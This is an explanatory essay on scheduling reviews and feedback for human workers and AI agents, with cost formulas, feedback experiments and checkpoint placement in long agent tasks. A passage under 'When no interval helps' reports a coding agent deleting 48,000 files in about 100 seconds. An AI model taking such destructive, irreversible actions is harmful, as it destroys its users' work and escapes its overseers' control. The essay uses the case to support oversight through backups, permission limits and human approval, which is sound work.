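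The damage d should include everything that grows with the delay. For an analyst paid $40 an hour who has to redo all the work since the error, that is about $40 per hour. An agent's wasted computing may cost much less, but someone still has to find where it went wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel. When a result looked wrong, people typically read from the beginning until they found the first bad step, explained the fix, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Both the reading and the redoing take longer the longer an error goes unnoticed.

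A cost that is the same no matter when someone finds the error, such as a fixed fee for restoring a database, does not affect the best interval, because it adds the same amount to the total for every interval T.

All the figures must use the same kind of hour. Suppose an agent makes as many errors per unit of work as the analyst but works five times as fast. Per clock hour, it makes five times as many errors, and each error wastes five times as much work. The interval shrinks from 5.5 hours to 1.1, and the amount of work between reviews stays the same. If the damage instead depends on clock time, as when customers see a wrong price on a website, only the error rate rises and the interval is about 2.4 hours.

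If ten copies of an agent all make the same mistakes, each mistake does ten times the damage, but a reviewer can find it by checking any one copy. The interval between reviews is then √10 times shorter, so the reviewer would check one of the ten copies every 1.7 hours.

If a job takes less time than the calculated interval, one review at the end is enough, unless the last step is hard to undo. The formula leaves out how people react to frequent checks, which may be a reason to choose the longer of two intervals that are otherwise about equally good.

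### When damage grows faster than the delay

An undiscovered error often does much more harm in its tenth hour than in its first, because later work builds on it, as happened with the misread headphone prices. The basic rule assumes that later hours do no more harm than the first.

Suppose the damage from an error found after t hours is a × t². Averaged over all the moments when the error could have arisen, that is aT²/3, so

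cost per hour = c/T + λaT²/3,

which is lowest when

T³ = 3c/(2λa).

If *a* is $10, an error does $10 of damage when found after one hour, $160 after four and $640 after eight. In the original example, the damage is the same at four hours but half as much at eight. The best interval falls from 5.5 hours to ∛90, or about 4.5 hours.

Choosing the wrong interval now adds more to the total cost than before, and too long an interval is worse than too short a one. Doubling the interval raises the total cost by 67%, while halving it adds 42%. A supervisor who suspects that errors snowball but can't say how fast should choose an interval on the short side. At the best interval, reviewing now accounts for twice as much of the total cost as damage does, so a schedule that seems to include too much reviewing may be about right.

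### When reviews miss errors

Suppose that each review finds an error with probability p, and that a miss at one review doesn't make a miss at the next any more likely. An error waits T/2 on average for its first review, then another T each time a reviewer misses it. The expected number of misses is (1 − p)/p, so the average delay is

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(2 − p)/(2p).

Putting this in place of T/2 in the cost formula gives

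T = √(2cp/(λd(2 − p))).

Parmigiani (1996) solved a more general version in *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, where the error rate can follow any pattern and inspections take time. For the $30 example, the simple formula gives these results:

| Detection probability | Best interval | Average detection delay | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5 hours | 2.7 hours | $11 |
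| 70% | 4.0 hours | 3.7 hours | $15 |
| 50% | 3.2 hours | 4.7 hours | $19 |
| 20% | 1.8 hours | 8.2 hours | $33 |

Reviewing more often makes up for only a small part of the loss from missed errors. If reviewers find half the errors and review every 5.5 hours, the total cost is $22 per hour. Reviewing every 3.2 hours instead would reduce that by $3, while finding every error would reduce it by $11.

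So reviewing less often but more thoroughly can lower the total cost. For a given error rate and damage, the lowest total cost rises with c(2 − p)/p. A 20-minute review that costs $30 and finds half the errors scores 30 × 3 = 90. A 40-minute review that costs $60 scores lower than 90 if it finds more than 80% of them. A reviewer who can find 90% by taking twice as long should do so, and can then review less often.

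Finding an error counts toward p only if the correction works. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed agent runs and judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A reviewer who rolls back such an agent without changing its instructions will probably find the same error at the next review.

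The figures in the table hold only if misses are random. Suppose instead that the reviewer always finds one half of the errors and can never recognize the other half. The detection probability is still 50%, but reviews do nothing about the second half, so only half of λ belongs in the formula. The best interval is then √(60/1), or 7.7 hours, instead of 3.2. With the same measured detection rate, the best schedule can therefore have more reviews than the basic rule gives if misses are random, or fewer if the reviewer always misses the same kinds of errors.

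A supervisor can find out which case applies by asking the reviewer to recheck, some time later, work that contains errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer finds about half of them the second time, the misses are mostly random and more reviews will help. If the reviewer finds almost none, they need better information or training, or someone else should review the work.

### When more reviews make detection worse

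The formula shortens the interval when detection is poor, but reviewers may well find less when they review more often. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. A supervisor who keeps recalculating the interval can then end up scheduling more and more reviews as detection gets worse. At 50% detection, the formula gives an interval of 3.2 hours. If the extra load cuts detection to 30%, the interval drops to 2.3 hours, which increases the load further.

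With reviews every 3.2 hours and 30% detection, the first step already raises the total cost to $27 per hour, from $22 under the original schedule. The shorter interval saves money only if detection stays above about 41%.

The difficulty arises because the formula treats p as fixed, but p depends on T. It's safer to try two or three intervals, measure detection at each and compare the total costs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the work to see how many of them reviewers catch, and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the paper's options are to slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. If none of these is possible, the supervisor has to accept a longer interval than the formula gives and reduce the error rate or the damage in some other way.

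### When no interval helps

Some errors do all their damage at once. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. With reviews every 5.5 hours, one would happen during the deletion in about 1 in 200 such incidents, and many of the files would already be gone. In the formula, this damage is a fixed amount per error that doesn't depend on T, so it gives no reason to review more often. Keeping backups outside the agent's reach, withholding permission to delete, or requiring a person's approval before the action would help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly allows automatic rules to handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, but still sends irreversible or high-impact ones to a person.

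Reviewing more often also doesn't help with errors that the reviewer can't recognize. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make some errors in patterns that people don't detect by looking at the output. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people complete a total of 40 trials, and in 5 of these the person failed to identify an error. Two of the 5 involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear whether the agent was wrong to sometimes pick a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, people saw that a cooking game was going badly but expected the agent to correct itself, and overlooked where the trouble had started. A clear standard would have helped with the hotels. For the headphones, comparing a few prices with the shop's website would work better than rereading the report ten more times.

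In other cases nobody can sensibly estimate the cost of the damage, such as what a false tip about an unsolved murder costs the police per hour. If the damage could be anything from $40 to $400,000 an hour, the formula gives intervals from 5.5 hours down to about three minutes, which is too wide a range to be useful.

A supervisor can then set a limit on risk instead. For a standby generator, *Inspection Policies* describes a way to choose the longest interval that keeps the chance of finding it broken in a power cut below a set level. For a worker whose reviews find every error, the chance that an undiscovered error is present at a random moment is about λT/2. To keep that chance below ε, the interval can be at most

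T = 2ε/λ.

At the error rate in the example, a 5% limit allows two hours between reviews and a 1% limit allows 24 minutes. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they don't have to put a price on the damage.

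## How often to give people feedback

The interval that is best for finding errors may be too short for giving feedback. The formula includes the time a review takes and the mistakes it catches, but a person who receives feedback also has to stop working, take in the comments and decide what to change. Someone whose supervisor always points out their mistakes may also stop looking for them.

A supervisor can check work more often than they comment on it. With the 5.5-hour interval from the earlier example, the supervisor would look at the analyst's work once or twice a day and fix anything urgent, such as the headphone prices, but might discuss the analyst's habits only every week or two. Several experiments are relevant to how often to have those discussions, though their results seem at first to contradict each other.

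### Feedback that interrupts the work

*The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance* (Lam, DeRue and colleagues, 2011) found that performance rose as feedback became more frequent and then fell, although researchers had long assumed that more was better. Participants worked on a 70-minute defense simulation and received feedback 2, 4, 7 or 14 times, according to SmartBrief's *How much feedback is too much?*. They did best with 7 rounds, or one every 10 minutes, and significantly worse with 14. Overly frequent feedback did the most harm early on, while people were still learning the task.

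Lam and colleagues argue that handling feedback takes up attention that the task needs. At high frequencies, people put less effort into the task, which accounted for their lower performance. The shape of the curve also depended on how positive people's mood was. The study tested only four frequencies, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 4 and 14 rounds. The peak also comes from a fast simulation, so it doesn't mean that an office worker needs feedback every 10 minutes.

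Saxena and Ganuthula (2025), in *Relationship between feedback frequency and task performance*, looked for physical signs that frequent feedback overloads people. They gave 96 students a six-minute test of 20 arithmetic questions. One group learned its score after every question, another after every five, and a third not at all. The group that got feedback every five questions had the highest average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The students also wore wristbands that measured heart rate, which usually rises with mental load. Overload from constant feedback should therefore have raised heart rate, but the group that got feedback after every question had the lowest, and the group that got it every five questions had the highest. The study weakly supports giving feedback at a moderate frequency, but it doesn't support overload as the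 reason.

### Reacting too strongly to the latest report

A weekly report is unlikely to overload anyone, but it can still mislead. *The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail* (Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez, 2016) describes a field experiment involving about 800 plumbers, painters and other repair professionals, run with Multiasistencia, a Spanish company that arranges home repairs for insurers. Customers rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the company, and the company counted anyone who gave 6 or less as a "detractor". Professionals with few enough detractors earned a monthly bonus.

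For three months in 2013, the researchers randomly varied whether professionals received reports weekly or monthly. Some reports gave only the number of detractors, while others listed the jobs that received bad scores.

| Type of report | Detractors in the four months before | Detractors during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, totals only | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Monthly, with details | 14.2% | 8.4% |
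| Weekly, totals only | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Weekly, with details | 14.5% | 11.2% |

All four groups improved, perhaps because the bonus was new. Only the group with detailed monthly reports did significantly better than the group with monthly totals. Professionals who received the same details weekly did not benefit from getting them sooner.

One possible reason is that people who learned early in the month that they had lost the bonus stopped trying. Casas-Arce and colleagues found some evidence of this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the weekly groups also did worse in the first week of a new month, when everyone's count had gone back to zero, particularly after a bad report the week before. Their results also became more variable after bad news, whereas giving up should have made them more uniformly poor. The researchers conclude that people gave too much weight to the latest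 report and changed how they worked based on very little information.

Professionals averaged only about 15 rated jobs a month, or roughly four a week. Someone whose true detractor rate is 10% will have no detractors in about two-thirds of weeks (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66) and a rate of at least 25% in the others. A professional who changes their approach after each bad week is mostly responding to luck.

The company's managers had expected weekly reports to work best, and insisted on putting three-quarters of the professionals in the weekly groups. After seeing the results, they gave everyone detailed monthly reports, and the differences between the groups disappeared. This is the best evidence on feedback frequency from a real workplace, but it comes from one company with a monthly bonus. *Performance feedback* (2022), an evidence review by CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, relies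 on the same experiment to conclude that more frequent feedback doesn't always help. The review also warns that no single study is strong evidence.

In laboratory experiments, Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is timely information always better?*, also found that frequent feedback led people to focus too much on recent data. *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes their first experiment, in which 76 students ran an imaginary shop that sold a perishable product. All of them eventually saw demand for every day, but some received the figures and placed orders daily, while others did so once or twice a week. The daily group earned the least, especially when demand varied widely. These students both ordered and saw results more often, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Casas-Arce and colleagues note that the students' reports also included all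 their past results, so adding the history to a frequent report may not be enough to stop people from focusing too much on the latest figure.

Extremely fast feedback may work differently. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, describes a similar stocking experiment in which people saw results every few seconds. Over hundreds of results, they made better decisions than people in earlier experiments of this kind. Luck largely averages out over that many results, but few jobs produce them that quickly.

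### When frequent feedback works better

Casas-Arce and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies favored frequent feedback. In a later study, *The Interaction Effects of Frequency and Specificity of Feedback on Work Performance* (2019), Park, Johnson and colleagues had 80 people fill simulated orders over 24 sessions. Those who received frequent feedback made fewer errors than those who received it rarely. Specific feedback worked better than general feedback only when feedback was rare.

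Whether more frequent feedback helps can also depend on how people are paid. *The relative effects of different frequencies of feedback on work performance* (Kang, Oah and Dickinson, 2003) compared feedback after every 30-minute session with feedback after every fourth session. The 35 students did a simple computer task of clicking, dragging and typing. Feedback after every session led to more completed work among students on incentive pay, who could earn more by acting on it, but not among those on hourly pay.

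For ten months, *The Effect of Feedback Frequency on Performance in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Chhokar, 1983) followed all the employees of a factory that made and repaired heat exchangers. Chhokar introduced safety training, goals and feedback in stages, and varied how often the feedback came. Feedback improved safe behavior beyond what training and goals had achieved, but once employees had reached the desired level, they didn't need the most frequent feedback schedule to stay there.

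Workplace records are poor evidence of how often to give feedback, because supervisors don't give it at random. *A Preliminary Examination into the Determinants of Supervisory Feedback Frequency* reports an experiment in which people supervised groups of four workers, played by actors with worksheets completed in advance. The supervisors gave feedback significantly more often to the poor performers. If managers in an office do the same, the weakest workers will tend to get the most feedback, so useful feedback can appear to harm performance.

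### Whether people learn to manage without feedback

Feedback can improve today's work without teaching people to do it alone. According to the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter published in 1984, feedback after every attempt helps people during practice but makes them worse later, because they rely on it instead of learning to notice their own errors.

The hypothesis comes from research on movement skills. *Does frequent augmented feedback really degrade learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) describes a golf experiment in which people practiced 100 putts. The group that heard its result after every putt did best during practice. In later tests, the best group was one that had received feedback only when a putt missed the target distance by more than 10%. That group still learned something from every putt, since no feedback meant the putt was within 10% of the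 target distance.

Marschall and colleagues then combined 40 studies and found no general effect of this kind. The effect appeared only in certain laboratory tasks, with extensive practice, when people were fine-tuning a movement rather than learning a new one. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found that less frequent feedback had no significant effect during practice or afterwards.

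The absence of an effect isn't conclusive, because most of the studies were far too small. An earlier analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, found that reduced feedback gave an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and 0.21 after a longer delay. This rise fits the hypothesis but could easily be chance (p = 0.47). McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, tested 72 people who putted from behind a screen that hid where the ball went. Some learned the result of all 50 putts, while others learned only half of the results, less and less often as practice went on. The two groups did not differ significantly in practice or the next day.

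So a supervisor shouldn't withhold useful feedback in the hope that people will learn more without it. But halving the feedback saves everyone time, and there is little sign that it does harm. Marschall and colleagues similarly conclude that instructors don't need to comment on every attempt.

A similar trade-off may exist in office work, although it is very different from putting. Goodman and Wood report in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning* that more specific feedback generally improves immediate performance but can undermine some of the learning people need to work independently. The analyst will fix the forecast fastest if someone points to the electronics column, but may learn more from finding the column after hearing that the total looks too high.

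### Immediate and delayed feedback

How often people receive feedback is separate from how soon after the work they receive it. Kuvaas (2016), in *Constructive Supervisor Feedback is not Sufficient*, calls these frequency and immediacy. For example, feedback at a weekly meeting can cover work from that morning or from last month.

How long to wait before giving feedback seems to depend on the task. CIPD cites education research that links immediate feedback to better learning on easy, procedural tasks. On difficult tasks that require new concepts, delayed feedback may work better because it gives learners time to think.

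Some delay can also help people who will later work without feedback. In an experiment in *How the timing of performance feedback impacts incentive-based individual performance*, people received feedback immediately, after a moderate delay or after a long one. In a second round without feedback, the group that had waited a moderate time did best. Immediate feedback had helped at first, but it can make people less inclined to look for chances to learn.

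The analyst should hear about the headphone prices at once because they are a procedural matter. It's better to discuss a questionable forecasting method later, when the analyst can compare the forecast with actual sales. Mistakes should still be corrected promptly, even if the discussion waits.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from noise, the part of a result that depends on luck. Frequent feedback did well in the order-filling experiment, where results were clear. A wrong item in an order is plainly an error, and the worker can usually see what to change. Frequent feedback did badly with fluctuating demand and customer scores, which are noisier. A homeowner's score of 4, for example, may reflect bad plumbing or a bad mood.

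A supervisor can estimate how many noisy results it takes to see a real change. If single results have a standard deviation of σ and the smallest change that matters is Δ, a rough minimum is

n = (2σ/Δ)².

With about (2σ/Δ)² results, a real change of size Δ is about as large as the biggest swing that luck would normally produce. For a detractor rate of 10%, σ (the standard deviation of a single rating) is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. To notice a rise to 20%, a supervisor therefore needs about (0.6/0.1)² = 36 ratings, which take more than two months to collect at 15 a month. Even a monthly total at Multiasistencia was therefore mostly noise, which may be why monthly totals did no better than weekly ones. Unlike the totals, the detailed reports let professionals think back over particular jobs.

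In both the repair and order-filling experiments, details helped when feedback was rare and made little difference when it was frequent. A worker who hears after every session that errors have gone up can probably work out why, but one who hears it only at the end of the month needs a list of the errors.

In the defense simulation, very frequent feedback did the most harm to beginners, but beginners also seem to want more of it. In *Evaluating feedback frequency preference and its relation to task performance* (Thibodeaux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 35 students could ask for feedback after each part of two tasks, and 86% of them asked less often as their performance improved. The study measured what people wanted, which may differ from what helps them most. Still, both results are consistent with giving beginners frequent feedback between attempts rather than during them.

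Most of the workplace-style experiments measured people while they were still getting feedback. The results can show which feedback schedule produces the best work during that time, but not which one leaves people best able to work without feedback.

### Starting intervals for three kinds of worker

The intervals below are for comments on how someone is working. They are a reasonable starting point, but no experiment has tested them on a range of jobs. Serious errors need correcting as soon as a reviewer finds them.

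| Worker | Starting interval | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, on work with clear right and wrong answers | After each finished piece of work, or daily if the pieces are short | Double the interval after about five pieces in a row without a serious error |
| Experienced worker, on familiar work | Every two weeks, and whenever the worker asks | Go back to weekly if the work changes or errors increase |
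| Anyone whose results are noisy | Monthly, with details of individual cases | Wait for about n results before drawing conclusions from an average |

A novice in a job where results vary a lot by chance needs separate schedules for feedback on method and feedback on results. A new salesperson can hear every day whether they followed the agreed steps with customers, but one day's sales are very weak evidence of how good they are. Their supervisor should discuss sales figures at most once a month, and compare several months at a time.

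Experienced workers may gain little from extra information about their own results. *Go beyond (your) average* reports a sales experiment in which promptly showing employees their personal averages had no significant effect on revenue.

A supervisor can also test whether someone has come to depend on feedback by spending two weeks checking the work and correcting serious errors but making no other comments. If the error rate stays about the same, less frequent feedback is probably safe. If it rises clearly, the worker still needs the feedback, or needs training that makes it unnecessary. If the worker makes few errors, two weeks may be too short to tell.

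An employer with many workers can assign feedback intervals at random, as Multiasistencia did. Managers there were confident about weekly reports and would probably have kept them without the experiment.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Some of the mechanisms have no obvious counterpart in agents. An agent doesn't put in less effort because a bonus is out of reach, its mood doesn't affect how much feedback it can handle, and a model with fixed weights doesn't lose the ability to spot errors because someone else keeps spotting them. Frequent advice helped the software-repair agents in *Cadence* with hard problems, so its main drawback for agents may be the cost.

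Agents may well overreact to the latest correction. An agent just told that electronics prices are in cents might divide every price in the catalog by 100. The reviewer should say which cases a correction covers, then rerun a few cases that were already right to make sure they still are.

A problem roughly like dependence on feedback arises when people judge agents. If a reviewer corrects an agent every hour, its success rate partly reflects the reviewer's work. Before lengthening the interval between reviews, the operator should test the agent on some runs without corrections, much as researchers test golfers after practice.

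People who manage agents can also react to random variation, as the students with daily sales figures did. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, and its operator rewrites the instructions after every failure. As with the ten-step task, a batch of ten runs has a 65% chance of at least one failure, even if nothing is wrong with the instructions. If the operator finds a clear cause in the trace, such as the misread prices, they can fix it after a single failure. Otherwise, it is better to repeat the task several times before changing anything.

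## Placing checks within one long agent task

Checking at regular intervals suits work that goes on indefinitely, but a single task has a beginning and an end. An early error can do more damage than a late one because it can spoil every step that follows. A supervisor therefore has to decide where in the task to check as well as how often.

### Every step, only at the end, or at chosen points

A reviewer who checks every step catches each error before anything builds on it, but may spend longer than doing the task by hand would take. Checking only at the end takes very little time when the run is clean, but if something went wrong near the start, the reviewer has to search the whole run for it and the agent has to redo nearly everything.

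Most commercial agents leave checking to the end. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found that most ran the whole task without asking whether the work so far was right. Some paused only when they couldn't continue, for instance because they lacked a password. Seven of the eight people in the researchers' first study disliked checking only at the end.

The third policy is to check at a few chosen points. Zhou and colleagues built a model to calculate which ones.

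### The confirm, diagnose, correct and redo model

In the model, as in the researchers' first study, the user confirms the result if it looks right. If it looks wrong, the user diagnoses and corrects the error, and the agent redoes the work from there. The best schedule is the one that takes the least of the user's time on average, including time spent waiting for the agent to redo work.

Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is right, and will next check after step j. If every step takes about the same time, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

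T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i)D + E + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms are:

- C is the time the user needs to confirm whether the work looks right after step j.
- P is the chance that all the steps since i are right. If each step succeeds with probability p, this is p^(j − i).
- V(j) is the expected time still to come after step j, with the best choice of later checks. After the last step it is zero.
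- F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one, p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p).
- D is the time to inspect one step. The user inspects each step from i + 1 until reaching the bad one.
- E is the time to explain the correction. It doesn't affect where the checks should go, because every error needs correcting at some point, so the calculation can leave it out.
- R is the time the agent takes to redo one step. It redoes everything from step m to step j.
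- V(m − 1) is the expected time still to come after the correction, when the last step known to be right is the one before the error.

The agent's first pass through the task takes the same time under every schedule, so the formula leaves it out too.

Since V(j) depends only on what happens after step j, the user can start at the last step and work backwards, finding the best next check from each step. This method is called dynamic programming.

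### A four-step example

Suppose the shop's agent has four steps: load the orders, convert the prices to dollars, fit a forecast and draft the purchase orders. Each step succeeds 90% of the time. Confirming takes 2 minutes, inspecting a step takes 1, and redoing a step takes 5.

If the first three steps are known to be right, the only remaining check is after step 4. There is a 10% chance that the step is wrong, in which case the user inspects it, waits for the agent to redo it, and is back at the same point:

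V(3) = 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 5 + V(3)).

V(3) appears on both sides because the second attempt can fail too. Collecting the V(3) terms gives 0.9 × V(3) = 2.6, so V(3) is 2.89 minutes.

If only the first two steps are known to be right, the next check can come after step 3 or step 4. Checking the two steps separately takes 2 × 2.89 = 5.78 minutes. With a single check after step 4,

V(2) = 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 10 + V(2)) + 0.09 × (2 + 5 + 2.89),

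which gives 4.43 minutes. The second term covers an error in step 3, after which the agent has to redo both steps. The third covers a correct step 3 followed by an error in step 4. One check is faster than two, so from here the agent should run to the end.

The same calculation for the earlier steps completes the table, in minutes:

| Last step known to be right | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
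|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | | | | **2.89** |
| Step 2 | | | 5.78 | **4.43** |
| Step 1 | | 7.32 | 7.19 | **6.62** |
| None | 9.51 | **8.80** | 9.32 | 9.45 |

The best schedule checks after step 2 and again at the end, and takes 8.80 minutes on average. Checking only at the end takes 9.45 minutes, and checking every step takes 4 × 2.89 = 11.56 minutes. If the first check finds that step 2 was wrong, only step 1 is known to be right, so the table puts the next check at the end.

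The model assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, that the user always recognizes a wrong one, and that an error spoils every later step until someone corrects it. It also assumes that the user has to read steps in order, but two experienced players of the cooking game in the first study skipped straight to the moments that mattered. Finding an error late does less harm when the user can diagnose it quickly, so people who know the task well can leave longer gaps between checks.

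### The test with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with checking only at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game. Each person supervised each kind of task under both schedules, with an error planted at the same place both times.

With checks at the calculated points, people finished in 228.9 seconds on average, instead of 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end. This 13.5% reduction ranged from 7.5% for image editing to 17.4% for shopping. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had only the latest steps to consider. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted them.

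The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Since the errors that make real runs fail tend to begin early, this pattern favors intermediate checks, especially one near the start.

But every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the per-step accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and an extra check would only add time to those runs. If error-free runs lose as much time as runs with late errors did, the average saving drops to about 7.5%.

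### More reliable agents need fewer checks

The researchers set the accuracy of each step at 87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for the game. Today's best agents are far more reliable on steps this simple. In a simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly as accuracy rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

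In the four-step example, the check after step 2 stops being worthwhile above roughly 92% accuracy. At 99%, a single check at the end takes 2.7 minutes on average, and adding the middle check raises that to 4.4 minutes.

Long tasks still need intermediate checks, because even a reliable agent will eventually make a mistake. The image-editing simulation used 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. With those times, the square-root rule for regular intervals puts checks about 12 steps apart at 99% accuracy and about 39 steps apart at 99.9%. A 400-step task would still have about ten checks at 99.9%.

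Accuracy can also vary within a task. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which steps 6 to 9 succeeded only 75% of the time and all the others succeeded at least 90% of the time. The best schedule had more checks among the four weak steps. If a supervisor sees from the log that an agent often fails at merging two databases, for example, they should check soon after the merge.

The estimate of accuracy should change as results come in. If an agent has done a type of step correctly 18 times out of 20, the estimate is 90%, and the four-step task needs a check in the middle. After ten more successes, the estimate is 28 out of 30, or 93%, and the check is no longer needed.

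Getting roughly the right number of checks seems to matter more than placing them exactly. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues placed checks at random and varied the average number. The total time was lowest with a moderate number of checks, and the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. *RippleCP* (2026) reports a similar result from a pilot study of saved copies of a coding agent's state. Nearly all the benefit came from having a saved copy at all, and very little from where in the task it was made.

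### Why the gaps should not shrink

Zhou and colleagues also tested a case where each confirmation takes longer than the last, as it would if there were more to review each time. The best schedule then had longer gaps toward the end. Luo and Ding prove a general result of this kind, which they call the nonuniformity principle.

In one model, an agent builds something in stages, such as the sections of a report, without knowing exactly what the person wants. The longer it works without a review, the further its work tends to drift from what the person wants. A review removes part of the error made since the last one. Each review takes more effort than the one before, because the person reads the whole draft so far.

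With a fixed number of reviews, the gaps in the best schedule then never get shorter. If reviews come after stages 5 and 8, for example, the gaps are 5 and 3 stages. Swapping the gaps moves the first review to stage 3 and leaves the second at stage 8. The expected error is the same, because the agent works for the same two lengths of time without a review, but the swapped schedule is better because the reviewer has less to read at the first review. This result doesn't cover the stretch after the last review.

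Luo and Ding also give a procedure for finding the best schedule, which assumes that error grows steadily between reviews and that reading time is proportional to the draft's length. It requires κ (kappa), the share of the error that remains after a review, and η (eta), which compares how fast reading time grows with how fast the agent drifts.

Take a task with 10 stages, 3 reviews and κ = 0.5. The procedure starts with reviews after stages 1, 2 and 3, then hands out the other seven stages one at a time, always where an extra stage costs least. Adding a stage to a gap that is already d stages long costs κ(d + 1) in extra error, plus η for every review that it pushes back. Adding one to the stretch after the last review costs d + 1, because nobody will correct that work. The first extra stage would cost:

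| Where the stage goes | η = 0.1 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first review | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Between the first and second | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Between the second and third | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| After the last review | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When η is 0.1, the first of the seven stages goes after the last review. A second stage there would add 2.0 to the total. The remaining six add less elsewhere, so each of the three gaps gets two of them, and the reviews come after stages 3, 6 and 9. When η is 0.9, delaying the early reviews adds a lot to the total. Three of the seven stages go after the last review, three go into the third gap and one goes into the second, so the reviews come after stages 1, 3 and 7.

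If the reviewer reads only what is new, the length of the whole draft doesn't affect how much work a review takes, so the reason for making some gaps longer no longer applies. The gaps before the reviews should then differ by no more than one stage. Uneven gaps are therefore better suited to a report whose sections have to fit together than to a list of separate jobs.

Luo and Ding tested several schedules in two experiments, with three reviews in ten stages. In one, an AI model wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers. In the other, it built 10 web pages. Models also played the human reviewer and graded the results from 1 to 10. The table gives average quality with its standard error:

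| Reviews after stages | Quality of writing | Tokens read by the reviewer | Quality of web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Any three reviews were much better than none. For writing, the differences among the five schedules with reviews were about the size of the standard errors, so the main advantage of early reviews was that they left less to read. For web pages, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 beat three late reviews by more than a point, but their lead over the nearly even schedule of 2, 5 and 8 was within the standard errors.

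The experiments are a fairly weak test of the principle. Only the late schedule broke the rule, because only its gaps shrank. A model that reads a draft also doesn't get tired or impatient as a person might. The results support reviewing early and not leaving all the reviews until late, but they don't show that a 1, 3, 6 schedule is better than even spacing.

### Checks triggered by events

In both models, errors are lost time or lost quality, which someone can still make up for. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrongly sent email or a deleted file is different, and suggest studying checks that are mandatory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Such a check depends on what the agent is about to do, so it can come at any time.

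The clearest place for a check is before an action that is hard to undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating attention before consequential, hard-to-undo changes, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the one who delegated the task. The purchase orders meet the first and last conditions. The list of actions that need approval should be short, because people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them.

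Software outside the agent should enforce the check, so that the agent doesn't have to recognize that an action is risky. In the prototype that accompanies *Agent-Native Applications*, the operator lists the tools that require approval. When an agent tries to use one of them, the software intercepts the request, pauses the run and shows the proposed action to a person.

Another good time to check is when an agent makes or changes a plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent looks for ambiguities in a plan before carrying it out. If an important choice is still open, it asks the user before starting work that depends on the answer. The agent also reviews its own work before reporting if a tool failed, if it departed materially from what was asked, or if it has made 10 tool calls or worked for 5 minutes. A person couldn't check that often, but can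 read the questions that come out of these reviews.

Agents can also ask for help themselves. Anthropic points out that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops may misread what the user wanted. These requests can't replace scheduled checks, because an agent asks only about problems it has noticed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) combines the two, with another model as the reviewer. The agent can ask for a review when it recognizes a failure, and the reviewer also checks on a schedule for failures the agent has missed, such as a long stretch without progress.

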